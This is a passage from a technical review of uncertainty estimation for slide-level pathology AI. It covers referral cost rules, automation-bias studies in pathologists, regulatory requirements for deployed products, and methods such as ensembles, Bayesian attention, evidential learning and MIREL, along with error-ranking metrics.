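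Checking the patch scores in MSIntuit would not reliably catch such errors. Five pathologists reviewed the 200 patches most predictive of MSI and the 200 most predictive of its absence, and found mucin in 28% of the first group and 6% of the second. Mucin tends to accompany MSI, but it also led to false positives. Specificity was 15 points higher when Saillard and colleagues used each patient's slide with the least mucin instead of the one with the most.

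### When to refer a case

Whether a person should check a prediction depends on the cost of the check and the cost of an error. Let p be the probability that the prediction is correct, C_r the cost of a review and C_e the cost of an uncorrected error. Accepting the prediction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_e. If the reviewer corrects every error, referring the case costs C_r. Referral is therefore cheaper when

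1 − p > C_r / C_e.

If a review costs 2 and an error costs 100, a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 2/100, or 2%, so the hospital should refer every case with a confidence below 98%.

The rule only works if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence on every case but is right only 90% of the time. The hospital then refers no cases for review, and its average cost is 0.10 × 100 = 10 per case, compared with 2 if it had reviewed them all. Over 1,000 cases, the total is 10,000 instead of 2,000.

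Underconfidence usually costs much less than overconfidence. If a model reports 90% confidence but is right 99.5% of the time, the hospital reviews every case at a cost of 2 each, when accepting the predictions would have cost an average of 0.5, so it loses 1.5 per case. With these costs, the hospital can lose at most 2 per case from underconfidence, compared with up to 98 from overconfidence.

Real errors also differ in severity. If a missed cancer is given a weight of 100 and a false alarm a weight of 10, the hospital should refer "no cancer" predictions to a pathologist when confidence is below 98%, but "cancer" predictions only when it is below 80%. With a single threshold, the hospital would either miss too many cancers or send pathologists many cases that don't need review.

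MSIntuit in effect applies a rule of this kind with a fixed threshold. With one scanner, 2 of the 210 patients it ruled out had MSI, and with the other, 4 of 222 did. By the formula, skipping the test is worthwhile only if the harm of missing an MSI patient is less than about 105 times the cost of a test with the first scanner, or 55 times with the second. The break-even point is actually somewhat higher because the standard tests also miss some cases. The condition is still hard to meet when the result can affect both immunotherapy and the care of relatives. The break-even point also reflects the average risk among the patients ruled out, and those just below the threshold probably have a higher risk than the rest.

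The threshold has to suit each laboratory. Saillard and colleagues set it using 30 slides from patients known to have MSI, aiming to catch 93% to 97% of such patients. With so few slides, the threshold depends on the one or two that score lowest, so it could easily be somewhat too high or too low.

Owkin's own marketing for *MSIntuit CRC* gives a higher estimate, with up to 70% of patients able to skip the standard test. It reports a negative predictive value of about 99%, meaning that 99% of the patients ruled out really lack MSI. This figure makes the tool look safer than it is, because most patients lack MSI to begin with. Of 1,000 patients, about 150 have MSI. If the tool ruled out 700 and was wrong about 1% of them, it would miss seven, or nearly 5% of those with MSI.

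In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) write that most deep learning applications in pathology cannot assess the uncertainty of a case and give an answer however ambiguous the tissue is. They argue that a model that declines to answer some cases is still useful if its remaining answers are good enough to act on. In their study, the high-confidence predictions were more accurate.

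The formula above assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer corrects only a share r of the model's errors, referral is worthwhile when

1 − p > C_r / (r × C_e).

With r = 0.5, the threshold in the example drops from 98% to 96%. For the overconfident model, reviewing everything would cost 7 per case instead of 2, because half the errors would survive review. The value of r depends partly on whether reviewers think for themselves when they can see the model's answer.

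### How readers respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, measured it in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half the images. The AI was a real cell detector that was accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

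The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the results looked worse at the 25% mark, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side of 25% moved to the wrong side along with the AI. The AI corrected an expert in only 29 cases. If a sample has too few tumour cells and the pathologist thinks it has enough, doctors may trust the DNA test too much.

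The 7% figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among experts who were given wrong advice must be higher. But the experiment had no second round without AI. Estimates of tumour percentage vary a lot, and some experts would probably have crossed the 25% mark on a second attempt even without it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The experts gave the AI estimate almost as much weight as their own (0.44 against 0.55), and they gave it more weight under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident in their assisted answers had relied on it more, so a pathologist's confidence is a weak safeguard against AI errors.

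The model in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) was an attention-based MIL model trained on 1,949 slides, each labelled only with its most severe lesion, whereas Rosbach's AI had learned from labelled cells. Eight pathologists diagnosed 115 biopsies from the throat area with and without the model, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The four possible diagnoses were normal tissue, low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (precancerous changes), and invasive carcinoma. With assistance, the pathologists saw the predicted diagnosis, a heatmap, and the model's confidence both as a percentage and as "high" or "low".

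Overall, the pathologists recognised more carcinomas with the model (88.8%) than without it (82.7%), missing 35 instead of about 54 in 312 readings. The model was also wrong in 19 of the 35 misses. These 19 involved only six slides, all of which the model had labelled low-confidence. Even so, in five of the readings, a pathologist who had found the carcinoma unaided missed it when using the model.

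The confidence score correctly flagged the predictions on these slides as uncertain, but the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway. Some diagnosed a carcinoma as low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. Specialists who missed the same kind of case tended to choose high-grade dysplasia, a less harmful mistake. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions. A stronger option would be to hide these predictions, since assistance did not measurably improve agreement with the expert diagnoses when confidence was low.

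The model also mistook three high-grade dysplasias for carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three. In another 12 readings, the model correctly predicted carcinoma with high confidence, but the pathologist chose high-grade dysplasia. So the pathologists sometimes trusted doubtful predictions too much and confident ones too little.

An earlier experiment separated the effects of right and wrong advice more clearly. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* describes how Kiani and colleagues had 11 pathologists distinguish two types of liver cancer on slides. With a model's assistance, their average accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%, and the difference was not significant. But this average combined large effects in opposite directions. Correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, while wrong advice multiplied them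 by 0.25. A pathologist who is normally right 90% of the time would be right about 97% of the time with correct advice and 69% with wrong advice.

The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these numbers probably don't carry over to a deployed product, but they do show that experience reduces the problem without removing it.

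Whether pathologists see a program's output before or after giving their own answer may matter a lot. In the FDA's reader study of Paige Prostate, 16 pathologists diagnosed 527 slides, seeing the program's output for each slide only after giving their own answer. Their sensitivity then rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, and specificity stayed about the same. On average, each pathologist changed a wrong "no cancer" to "cancer" or "defer" on 13.3 of the 171 cancer slides, and made the reverse change on only 0.75. This ratio is far better than the 29 to 38 in Rosbach's experiment, although the tasks and programs were different.

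The study still somewhat overstates the program's benefit. The FDA counted "defer for more information" as a correct answer on cancer slides, and about four in five of the cancer slides that pathologists got wrong alone but right with the program were marked "defer", not "cancer". Pathologists also always did the assisted reading second, so some of the gain could come from looking twice. The FDA expects a substantially smaller benefit per patient, because a typical patient has many biopsy samples and pathologists can order more stains when in doubt.

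*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends an independent first reading, calibrated probabilities, and overlays that the pathologist can switch off. The independent reading takes time, so a laboratory that buys software to save time may be tempted to skip it.

All of these experiments measured diagnoses, and none followed patients who were treated based on a wrong AI answer. They show that wrong advice can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, so it is reasonable to infer that slide-level models could harm patients. Heart medicine has more direct evidence. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

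### Deployed products and what regulators require

Official and company documents show that products trained without patch labels have already reached the market. The table compares three of them.

| Product | Label used in training | What the user sees | Confidence for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | Cancer or benign, from the slide's diagnostic report | "Suspicious" or "not suspicious", plus one marked spot | No |
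| ArteraAI Prostate | Whether the patient's cancer spread or caused death | Risk categories and, for some patients, a 10-year risk | No |
| MSIntuit | MSI status of the tumour | "MSS-AI" or "Undetermined" | No |

"Undetermined" covers every tumour above the threshold, including those the model scores as almost certain to have MSI, so the label does not necessarily mean that the model is uncertain. The products also differ in where doctors may use them. Owkin lists MSIntuit as approved for diagnosis in the European Union, registered in the United Kingdom and limited to research use in the United States. It describes a second version as still under development in Europe and the United States.

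ArteraAI Prostate estimates the risk that prostate cancer will spread or cause death within ten years. A 10-year risk of 3% does not show whether the model was trained on enough similar patients to make that forecast reliable. In the validation study described in the FDA's decision summary, 3.3% of patients in the "low" category had cancer that spread within ten years. Among African American patients in that category, the estimate was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for everyone else. The 9.0% is very uncertain because the study had only 72 African American patients in total, but both groups receive the same "low" label. The FDA lists mismanagement of care as a probable risk when the reported risk is too high or too low.

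For diagnostic software such as Paige Prostate, the FDA requires tests of whether the marked areas are correct, whether results are consistent across scanners, and whether pathologists do better with the software than without it. Many research papers on MIL omit the first test and report only slide-level results. In a comparison of three scanners reported in the FDA's summary, all 35 cancer slides got the correct label every time, but 6 of 36 benign slides got a wrong label at least once. A pathologist who sees only one scan cannot tell when another scanner would have produced a different label.

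For prognostic software, the FDA (2025) order on ArteraAI Prostate requires evidence of reproducibility and clinical validation on independent data, with separate results for relevant patient groups. It does not require a comparison of doctors with and without the software, or a localisation test, presumably because a future metastasis has no location on the slide. In both categories, the label must describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. Neither set of rules requires the software to show a confidence level for each case, or the manufacturer to prove that confidence drops when the software is wrong.

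Instead, the rules rely heavily on the person using the software. According to RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*, the FDA regards review by a qualified pathologist as a way to reduce the risk of false results from Paige Prostate. The reader study supports this view for pathologists who finish their own reading before consulting the software. It is less reassuring for those who don't, given the experiments on automation bias.

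Few such products have FDA authorisation. In a search that ended in February 2026, Matzko and colleagues found only four for cancer that use whole-slide images, and the FDA cleared another, ArteraAI Breast, in May. They discuss at least nine with European approval, but European records are hard to search, and critics say the records often document training and validation poorly. Matzko and colleagues also note that American laboratories can use models they developed themselves without FDA authorisation, so counting authorised products is a poor way to estimate how many models are in use.

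## How uncertainty scores for bags and instances are produced

Paige Prostate, ArteraAI Prostate and MSIntuit show no confidence for individual cases, but almost any slide classifier can produce one at no extra cost. Its last layer gives a raw score to each class. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, so the results are positive and sum to one. The largest of them, the maximum softmax probability, is the confidence described in the first section. The entropy is

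H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Dividing the entropy H by ln C, where C is the number of classes, gives a score from 0 (certain) to 1 (all classes equally likely). With two classes, a slide with a tumour probability of 0.97 scores 0.19, and entropy and maximum probability always rank slides in the same order. With three classes, the two rankings can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but their normalised entropies are 0.63 and 0.95.

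The same formulas work for patches if the model gives each patch a probability. Attention models don't, so researchers often use the attention score instead. The weight of 0.02 in the earlier example is well above average, but treating it as a tumour probability would imply a 98% probability that the patch is normal. Liu and Ji suggest that such small weights are one reason attention scores gave poor uncertainty estimates for patches on CAMELYON16.

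A single network's probabilities also don't show whether another network that fits the training data equally well would give different ones. Liu and Ji trained an attention model on bags of points in a plane, where the points formed one positive and two negative clusters. When the model scored single points, it was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, and it was confident in empty regions far from all the training points.

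### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. If it stays on at test time, every run gives a slightly different prediction. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting points. Both methods average the predictions to get the final answer, and the formula from the first section splits the entropy of that average into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

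Liu and Ji used ten networks for their ensemble and ten runs of one network for dropout, with a quarter of the units in the dropout layers switched off. Both need ten runs per slide, but the ensemble also needs ten rounds of training. In pathology, this repetition takes less computation than one might expect, because the large pretrained network computes the patch features once and only the small network that uses them runs again.

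Both methods can also score patches, but repeating the scoring does not correct a poor score. Ten attention weights near 0.0001 still average about 0.0001. Because the networks learn from the same slide labels and features, they can also make the same error, as when all ten lung-scan classifiers missed the same diseased region.

### Disagreement among foundation models

Shen and colleagues try to avoid errors that come from shared features. They argue that if a foundation model represents a slide in a biased or incomplete way, a classifier built on it can be consistent and still overconfident. Their method, CALIFUSE, therefore compares classifiers built on up to five foundation models. Each classifier gives class probabilities for the whole slide and for smaller portions of it, called chunks.

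The first of two confidence scores uses the slide predictions. CALIFUSE finds the class with the most votes and combines the probabilities into one set, q, as follows:

- If all the classifiers agree, q comes from the most confident one.
- If some agree, q is the average of the two most confident classifiers in the majority.
- If each picks a different class, q is the average of them all.

The second score uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), which measures how much a set of predictions differ. It has the same form as the mutual information in the first section, with the chunk predictions of all the classifiers in place of different versions of one model:

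JS = entropy of the average chunk prediction − average entropy of the chunk predictions

decision score = 1 − H(q) / ln C

evidence score = 1 − JS / ln C

The final confidence is the average of the two scores. Shen and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and did not tune them.

The decision score can be high even when the classifiers disagree. If the five classifiers give tumour probabilities of 0.97, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, they all vote for tumour, so q comes from the first and the decision score is 0.81. Averaging the probabilities would give 0.66 and a score of only 0.08. If three classifiers vote for tumour and two against, and the two most confident tumour votes both have a probability of 0.95, the decision score is 0.71 however strongly the two dissenters disagree, and their dissent can lower the confidence only through the evidence score.

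Shen and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with the evidence score, which mixes disagreement between models with differences between parts of the slide. If all five models agree that the same half of the chunks is clearly tumour (0.99) and the other half is clearly normal (0.01), the score is 0.08. If every model gives every chunk a probability of 0.5, the score is 1, because identical predictions have no divergence.

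CALIFUSE ranked errors well in the tests described earlier, so these cases may be uncommon, or the two scores may compensate for each other. CALIFUSE produces a confidence score for the slide but none for individual patches. Shen and colleagues call the fusion step "training-free", but each foundation model needs its own trained classifier. They also count feature extraction as preprocessing, although a hospital would have to run every new slide through all five foundation models.

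### Distributions over attention weights and bag features

Bayesian attention gives each patch a distribution of possible attention weights instead of a single weight. One way to do this is with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Here the input is the list of numbers that describes a patch, and the output is the patch's attention value.

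An exact Gaussian process compares every training patch with every other. Even one slide of 10,000 patches requires a table of 100 million entries, and computing time grows with the cube of the number of patches. Sparse versions compare each patch with a small set of learned prototypes, called inducing points. A patch that resembles none of them generally keeps a wide distribution.

Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2025), in *SGPMIL*, build on an earlier method of this kind, Gaussian-process attention (AGP). For each slide, both methods draw several sets of attention weights from the learned distribution. Each set produces its own slide representation and its own class probabilities. The average of the probabilities is the prediction, their spread gives the slide's uncertainty, and the spread of a patch's weights gives a score for the patch. Training maximises

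E_q(A)[ln p(Y | A)] − KL(q(U) ‖ p(U))

where A stands for the attention values, Y for the slide label and U for the attention values at the prototypes. The first term rewards weights that lead to the right slide label. The second penalises a learned distribution q(U) that moves far from the prior p(U).

According to Lolos and colleagues, AGP is numerically unstable and scales poorly to large datasets. SGPMIL changes the sampling during training and adds a learned linear function of the patch features to the mean attention. It also relaxes the normalisation of the weights.

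Bayes-MIL instead multiplies the signals in some layers by random noise, whose distribution it learns, and then smooths attention across neighbouring patches. Lolos and colleagues object that the range of this smoothing has to be set by hand. Liu and Ji ran Bayes-MIL with 16 samples per slide, which took somewhat more computation than their dropout with ten runs.

In all these methods, the uncertainty of a weight is about how much the patch should contribute to the slide representation, not whether the patch is tumour. If two tumour patches look the same, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same prediction as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so both weights can be very uncertain even though both patches are obviously tumour. A model that can classify a slide from the obvious tumour patches alone can also give a subtle tumour patch a weight near zero with little uncertainty.

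Zhao, Chen and Zhao, in *RPMIL*, place the distribution after pooling. Their network compresses all the patches of a slide into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the slide representation. It then draws samples from this normal distribution, combines each with the patch features and averages the resulting predictions. The loss has three parts:

L = cross-entropy + 0.5 × KL + 0.5 × MSE

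The KL term pulls the distribution towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The MSE term keeps the average sample close to the single representation that ordinary attention pooling would produce.

RPMIL's variance may be a poor warning of error. The KL term pulls it towards 1 on every slide, and no part of the loss directly rewards a larger variance on slides the model gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the method by accuracy, F1 score and AUROC, which measure how well it classifies slides but not whether its uncertainty is useful. They tried up to 1,000 samples per slide and found that more samples improved classification. The variance describes the whole slide, so it provides no uncertainty for single patches.

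### Evidential learning

Evidential learning tries to separate different kinds of uncertainty in a single run. For each class c, the network outputs a non-negative number e_c, called the evidence. With C classes, the formulas are:

α_c = e_c + 1

S = Σ_c α_c

expected probability of class c = α_c / S

u = C / S

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. The uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as the total evidence grows. The belief in class c is e_c / S, and the beliefs across all classes plus u sum to 1.

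The table shows four possible outputs for a slide. Mutual information is the epistemic part of the entropy, in bits.

| Evidence for normal, tumour | α | Tumour probability | u | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.279 |
| 49, 49 | 50, 50 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0, 8 | 1, 9 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.061 |
| 9, 89 | 10, 90 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

An ordinary classifier could not distinguish the first row, where the model has no evidence, from the second, where it has plenty of evidence for both classes. The last two rows have the same tumour probability but a tenfold difference in u.

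The mutual information comes from a closed formula, so no sampling is necessary:

mutual information = −Σ_c (α_c / S) [ln(α_c / S) − ψ(α_c + 1) + ψ(S + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, and dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. In the first row, the total uncertainty is one bit. The formula assigns only 0.28 of it to epistemic uncertainty and the other 0.72 to noise in the data, even though the model has no evidence at all. It therefore matters whether a paper reports u or mutual information.

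The word "evidence" suggests a count of similar training examples, but the network simply learns whatever values reduce its loss. A common version of the loss, with y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, is

Σ_c [(y_c − α_c / S)² + α_c (S − α_c) / (S² (S + 1))]

The first term penalises wrong probabilities, and the second penalises a wide distribution. The third and fourth rows of the table both give tumour a probability of 0.9, but on a tumour slide the third has a loss of 0.036 and the fourth a loss of 0.022. The network can therefore lower its loss just by increasing the evidence. An additional penalty on evidence for the wrong classes limits this.

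Applying evidential learning to patches requires patch labels or a substitute. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *An Explainable and Evidential Multiple Instance Learning Framework*, create provisional labels from two attention maps. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, add the two, and label patches with a sum above 0.7 as cancer. An evidential classifier then learns from these labels but ignores patches for which its u is 0.8 or more.

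This filter is fairly lenient, since with two classes any total evidence above 0.5 is enough to pass it. It also removes patches the classifier is uncertain about, which are not necessarily the mislabelled ones. If attention consistently highlights inflamed tissue, the classifier can learn to call it cancer with low uncertainty. The rescaling is also a problem because it gives the top patch in each map a value of 1, so at least one patch on every slide exceeds 0.7. This may do little harm in the subtyping tasks that Shi and colleagues mainly studied, where every slide contains cancer, but on a tumour-free slide that patch's label would be wrong.

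### MIREL: from a slide classifier to a patch estimator

Liu and Ji designed their method, multi-instance residual evidential learning (MIREL), to estimate uncertainty for bags and instances together. It starts from an ordinary MIL network, with f and g as in the first section:

slide prediction = g(Σ_k f(x_k))

The sum can also be a mean, a maximum or an attention-weighted average. MIREL replaces the last layer with one that outputs evidence, which gives the slide its Dirichlet distribution. For a single patch x, Liu and Ji propose to skip the pooling:

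T(x) = g(f(x))

This is possible because f(x) has the same format as the pooled features. To show that T(x) is also a sensible patch score, they imagine a slide made of n copies of the same patch. Under the standard assumption, the slide and the patch must have the same label. Mean and maximum pooling both return f(x) because all n copies have the same features. Attention pooling does too, because it gives every copy the same weight, 1/n. The slide prediction is therefore g(f(x)), so if the classifier is right about this slide, T(x) is right about the patch.

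A plain sum would give g(n f(x)), so with sum pooling the argument works only for n = 1. A slide with one patch would also be enough for the other pooling rules. The proof assumes that the classifier is right about every possible bag, including every bag with a single patch, so it already assumes its conclusion that the classifier can classify patches.

Liu and Ji also argue that a good but imperfect slide classifier is likely to give a good patch estimator. This is plausible, but high accuracy on real slides does not guarantee it, because no real slide consists of 10,000 identical patches. In the earlier example, where tumour and inflamed patches always occur together, a classifier that detects inflammation would classify every real slide correctly. But it would also label a slide made of copies of one inflamed patch as positive, even though that slide contains no tumour. T(x) would then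 be wrong about the patch, and possibly very confident.

T(x) can fail even if f perfectly separates tumour from normal tissue. Let f(x) be 1 for tumour patches and 0 for normal ones, so that mean pooling gives the share of tumour on the slide. If tumour covers 1% to 40% of every positive slide, a classifier could label slides positive when the share is between 0.5% and 60%, and negative otherwise. It would make no mistakes on these slides, but it would label a slide made entirely of tumour patches negative, so T(x) would be wrong for every tumour patch. Real networks probably learn smoother rules, but training on slide labels does not guarantee this.

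A more realistic problem is that g is trained only on pooled features. With mean pooling, the features of a slide with 1% tumour differ from those of a healthy slide by only 1% of the difference between typical tumour and healthy patches. T(x) applies g to single patches, and a tumour patch is 100 times as far from the healthy average as that slide is. Attention reduces this gap for patches with large weights, because the pooled features resemble them. Patches with weights near zero hardly affect the slide prediction, so training does little to correct T(x) for them.

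Liu and Ji expect g to give high uncertainty for such unfamiliar input. But in their example with points in a plane, the ordinary attention model was overconfident far from its training data, and the evidential version was more uncertain in only some of these regions.

#### The residual and the weighted evidence

To correct T(x), MIREL adds a learned term, called a residual:

R(x) = g(f(x)) + r(f(x))

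The function r is a small extra layer. Liu and Ji limit its output to between −1 and 1 and multiply T(x) by it to get the correction. The correction can at most double a score or cancel it, so it cannot turn a negative score into a positive one. If tumour has a negative score and normal a positive one, the correction alone can make them equal but cannot reverse the decision. However, MIREL's training can also correct the patch by changing f.

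On a negative slide, MIREL trains R(x) to call every patch negative. On a positive slide, it combines the evidence of all the patches and trains the result to be positive:

combined evidence = Σ_k w_k e_k / Σ_k w_k

The weight w_k is the tumour probability that T gives to patch k. Likely tumour patches therefore count for more.

For example, a slide might have one tumour patch, with evidence of 8 for tumour and 0 for normal, and two normal patches with the reverse. The patches' tumour probabilities, and therefore their weights, are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The combined evidence is 6.5 for tumour and 1.5 for normal, which gives the slide a tumour probability of 0.75. With equal weights, the probability would be 0.37, and training would push the normal patches much harder towards "tumour".

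The weighting works less well when there are 9,999 normal patches with the same evidence. The tumour patch then gets only 0.09% of the total weight, and the combined tumour probability is 0.10. Training on such a slide would push up the tumour evidence almost entirely in normal patches. For the tumour patch to have half the weight, each normal patch would need a tumour probability of 0.00009, which requires about 11,000 units of evidence for "normal". Training on healthy slides counteracts this push, but small metastases are still difficult for the method.

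This may help explain why the residual did not improve patch scores on CAMELYON16. There, the plain T(x) with dropout, an ensemble or evidential learning ranked patch errors better than MIREL did. The weights also come from T itself, so if T confidently mistakes inflamed tissue for tumour, those patches get large weights and training reinforces the mistake.

Liu and Ji also offer a theoretical argument for the weighting. They compare three losses for positive slides: the loss on the combined evidence (L_A), a weighted average of the patch losses (L_B) and a plain average (L_C), where the last two treat every patch as positive. They prove that

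L_A ≤ L_B ≤ L_C

if the loss is convex and patches with larger weights have smaller losses. From this they conclude that L_A is a tighter upper bound on the ideal loss, which would use the true patch labels.

The proof ranks the three losses but does not show that L_A is above the ideal loss, and L_A can be far below it. For example, if an inflamed patch has nearly all the weight and strong evidence for tumour, L_A is close to zero. The ideal loss is large in that case, because the inflamed patch is normal and the real tumour patch may have been classified as normal. Liu and Ji also acknowledge that the loss they use is not strictly convex. The better argument for L_A is empirical, since it gave the best patch uncertainty of the three losses on bags of everyday photographs, though L_B was slightly better on handwritten digits.

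MIREL takes little compute, because one run of one network gives an uncertainty for the slide and for every patch. It also works with several pooling designs. But training the patch estimator became unstable when f was a deeper network, so for the photographs Liu and Ji trained only r on the patch task and used the slide task alone to train f. The instability matters less in pathology, where f is usually a small network on top of precomputed features.

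### Do evidential scores measure missing knowledge?

Epistemic uncertainty should normally shrink as a model learns from more examples of the same kind. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, a different group from the one behind CALIFUSE, show that many evidential methods do not behave this way. For a common class of losses, they prove that training pushes the α values towards a fixed target:

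α_c = 1 + p_c / λ

Here p_c is the true probability of class c for this kind of input, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises evidence. The formula does not include the size of the training set.

For a kind of slide that contains tumour 90% of the time, the target is α = (2, 10) and u is 0.17 when λ = 0.1. When λ = 0.01, the target is (11, 91) and u is 0.02. The developer can therefore make the model look more certain by lowering λ, without adding any slides. The target for S is also C + 1/λ for every familiar slide, whether easy or hard, so u would be the same for all of them and could not rank them by risk of error, though the expected probabilities still could.

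The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so u will vary somewhat in real networks. But when Shen, Ryu and colleagues trained models on image datasets of different sizes, the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant while accuracy rose. The theorem does not cover MIREL's loss, which gives extra weight to classes with little evidence. The researchers tested a method with this loss in their other experiments, where it performed much like the rest.

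Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, use a different reference, the spread of predictions from an ordinary model retrained on many fresh training sets of the same size. The spread predicted by an evidential model should roughly match this reference. In a simple simulation with one input variable and 100 retrained models, it did not match at any of the six values of λ they tried.

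The reasons depend on the type of loss. Some losses depend only on the expected probability, so they have the same value for α = (1, 9) and α = (10, 90). With these losses, repeated training on the same data gave very different amounts of evidence. Other losses keep decreasing as evidence increases, and the evidence was still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty on evidence stabilises both types, but Jürgens and colleagues argue that the penalty then acts as an "uncertainty budget" whose size depends on λ.

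Jürgens and colleagues' general theorem shows only that the evidential model differs from the reference for at least one value of λ and one input. This leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could work, so their case against evidential learning depends mostly on the simulations. They also say that their reference is not necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty, so a supporter of evidential learning could reject it as the standard.

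In defence of evidential learning, Liu and Ji cite Deng and colleagues, who showed that it can be derived from PAC-Bayesian bounds, which are guarantees about a model's average error on new data. This does not answer the criticism, because a guarantee about average error does not show that u is right for a particular slide.

The critics offer a better defence of evidential methods, which is that many applications need only a ranking, and a score can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones even if its absolute values mean little. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains their good results in out-of-distribution detection, and Shen, Ryu and colleagues similarly describe the methods as out-of-distribution detectors. On this view, a hospital could use u to flag unusual slides, but it should not read u = 0.02 as a 2% chance of error or as proof that more training data would not help.

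Shen, Ryu and colleagues also propose a fix: train several ordinary models on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This requires the extra training of an ensemble, but each new case still needs only one run. In their tests on photographs, the method was among the best at both detecting unfamiliar images and ranking errors.

The repair would probably help less with patches than with slides. If all the models learn from slide labels, they can agree on the same wrong patch, and the evidential network would then learn to reproduce their agreement. The standard also needs adjusting for patches, because uncertainty should not shrink to zero where slide labels cannot determine what a patch is, as with the inflamed tissue. An evidential model's uncertainty may also fail to shrink, but λ limits it in the same way for every patch,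 including those the slide labels do identify.

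## Measures of whether uncertainty tracks errors

Softmax confidence, the spread of ten dropout runs and the evidential u have different scales, but the same basic test works for all three. A researcher sorts the predictions from most to least confident and checks where the wrong ones rank. The table shows this for ten slides from an imaginary model whose two mistakes are at ranks 7 and 9.

| Rank | Prediction | Raw confidence | Rescaled confidence | Error rate from rank 1 to here |
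|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 6 | right | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.74 | 1/7 |
| 8 | right | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1/8 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.66 | 2/9 |
| 10 | right | 0.90 | 0.62 | 2/10 |

### Separating right from wrong predictions

AUROC can measure how well a model separates tumour slides from tumour-free ones, but it can also measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. This error-ranking AUROC is the chance that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one:

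AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (right predictions × wrong predictions)

Eight right and two wrong predictions form 16 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. Six right predictions have higher confidence than the error at rank 7, and seven have higher confidence than the error at rank 9, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

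AUROC can be high when errors are rare, even if the most uncertain predictions are correct. Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 10,000 patches, and only 100 of the correctly classified patches are more uncertain than these ten. The AUROC is 0.99, but a pathologist who starts with the most uncertain patch has to check 100 correctly classified patches before reaching the first error.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) makes this visible. A common way to compute it is average precision:

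average precision = (1 / number of errors) × Σ (share of errors among the patches checked so far, at each error found)

For the 10,000 patches it is only 0.05. On the ten slides, a reader who works upwards from rank 10 finds errors on the second and fourth slides. The precision is 1/2 at each error, so the average is 0.5. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) uses AUROC to test whether uncertainty ranks errors above successes overall, and average precision to test whether it is useful when errors are rare.

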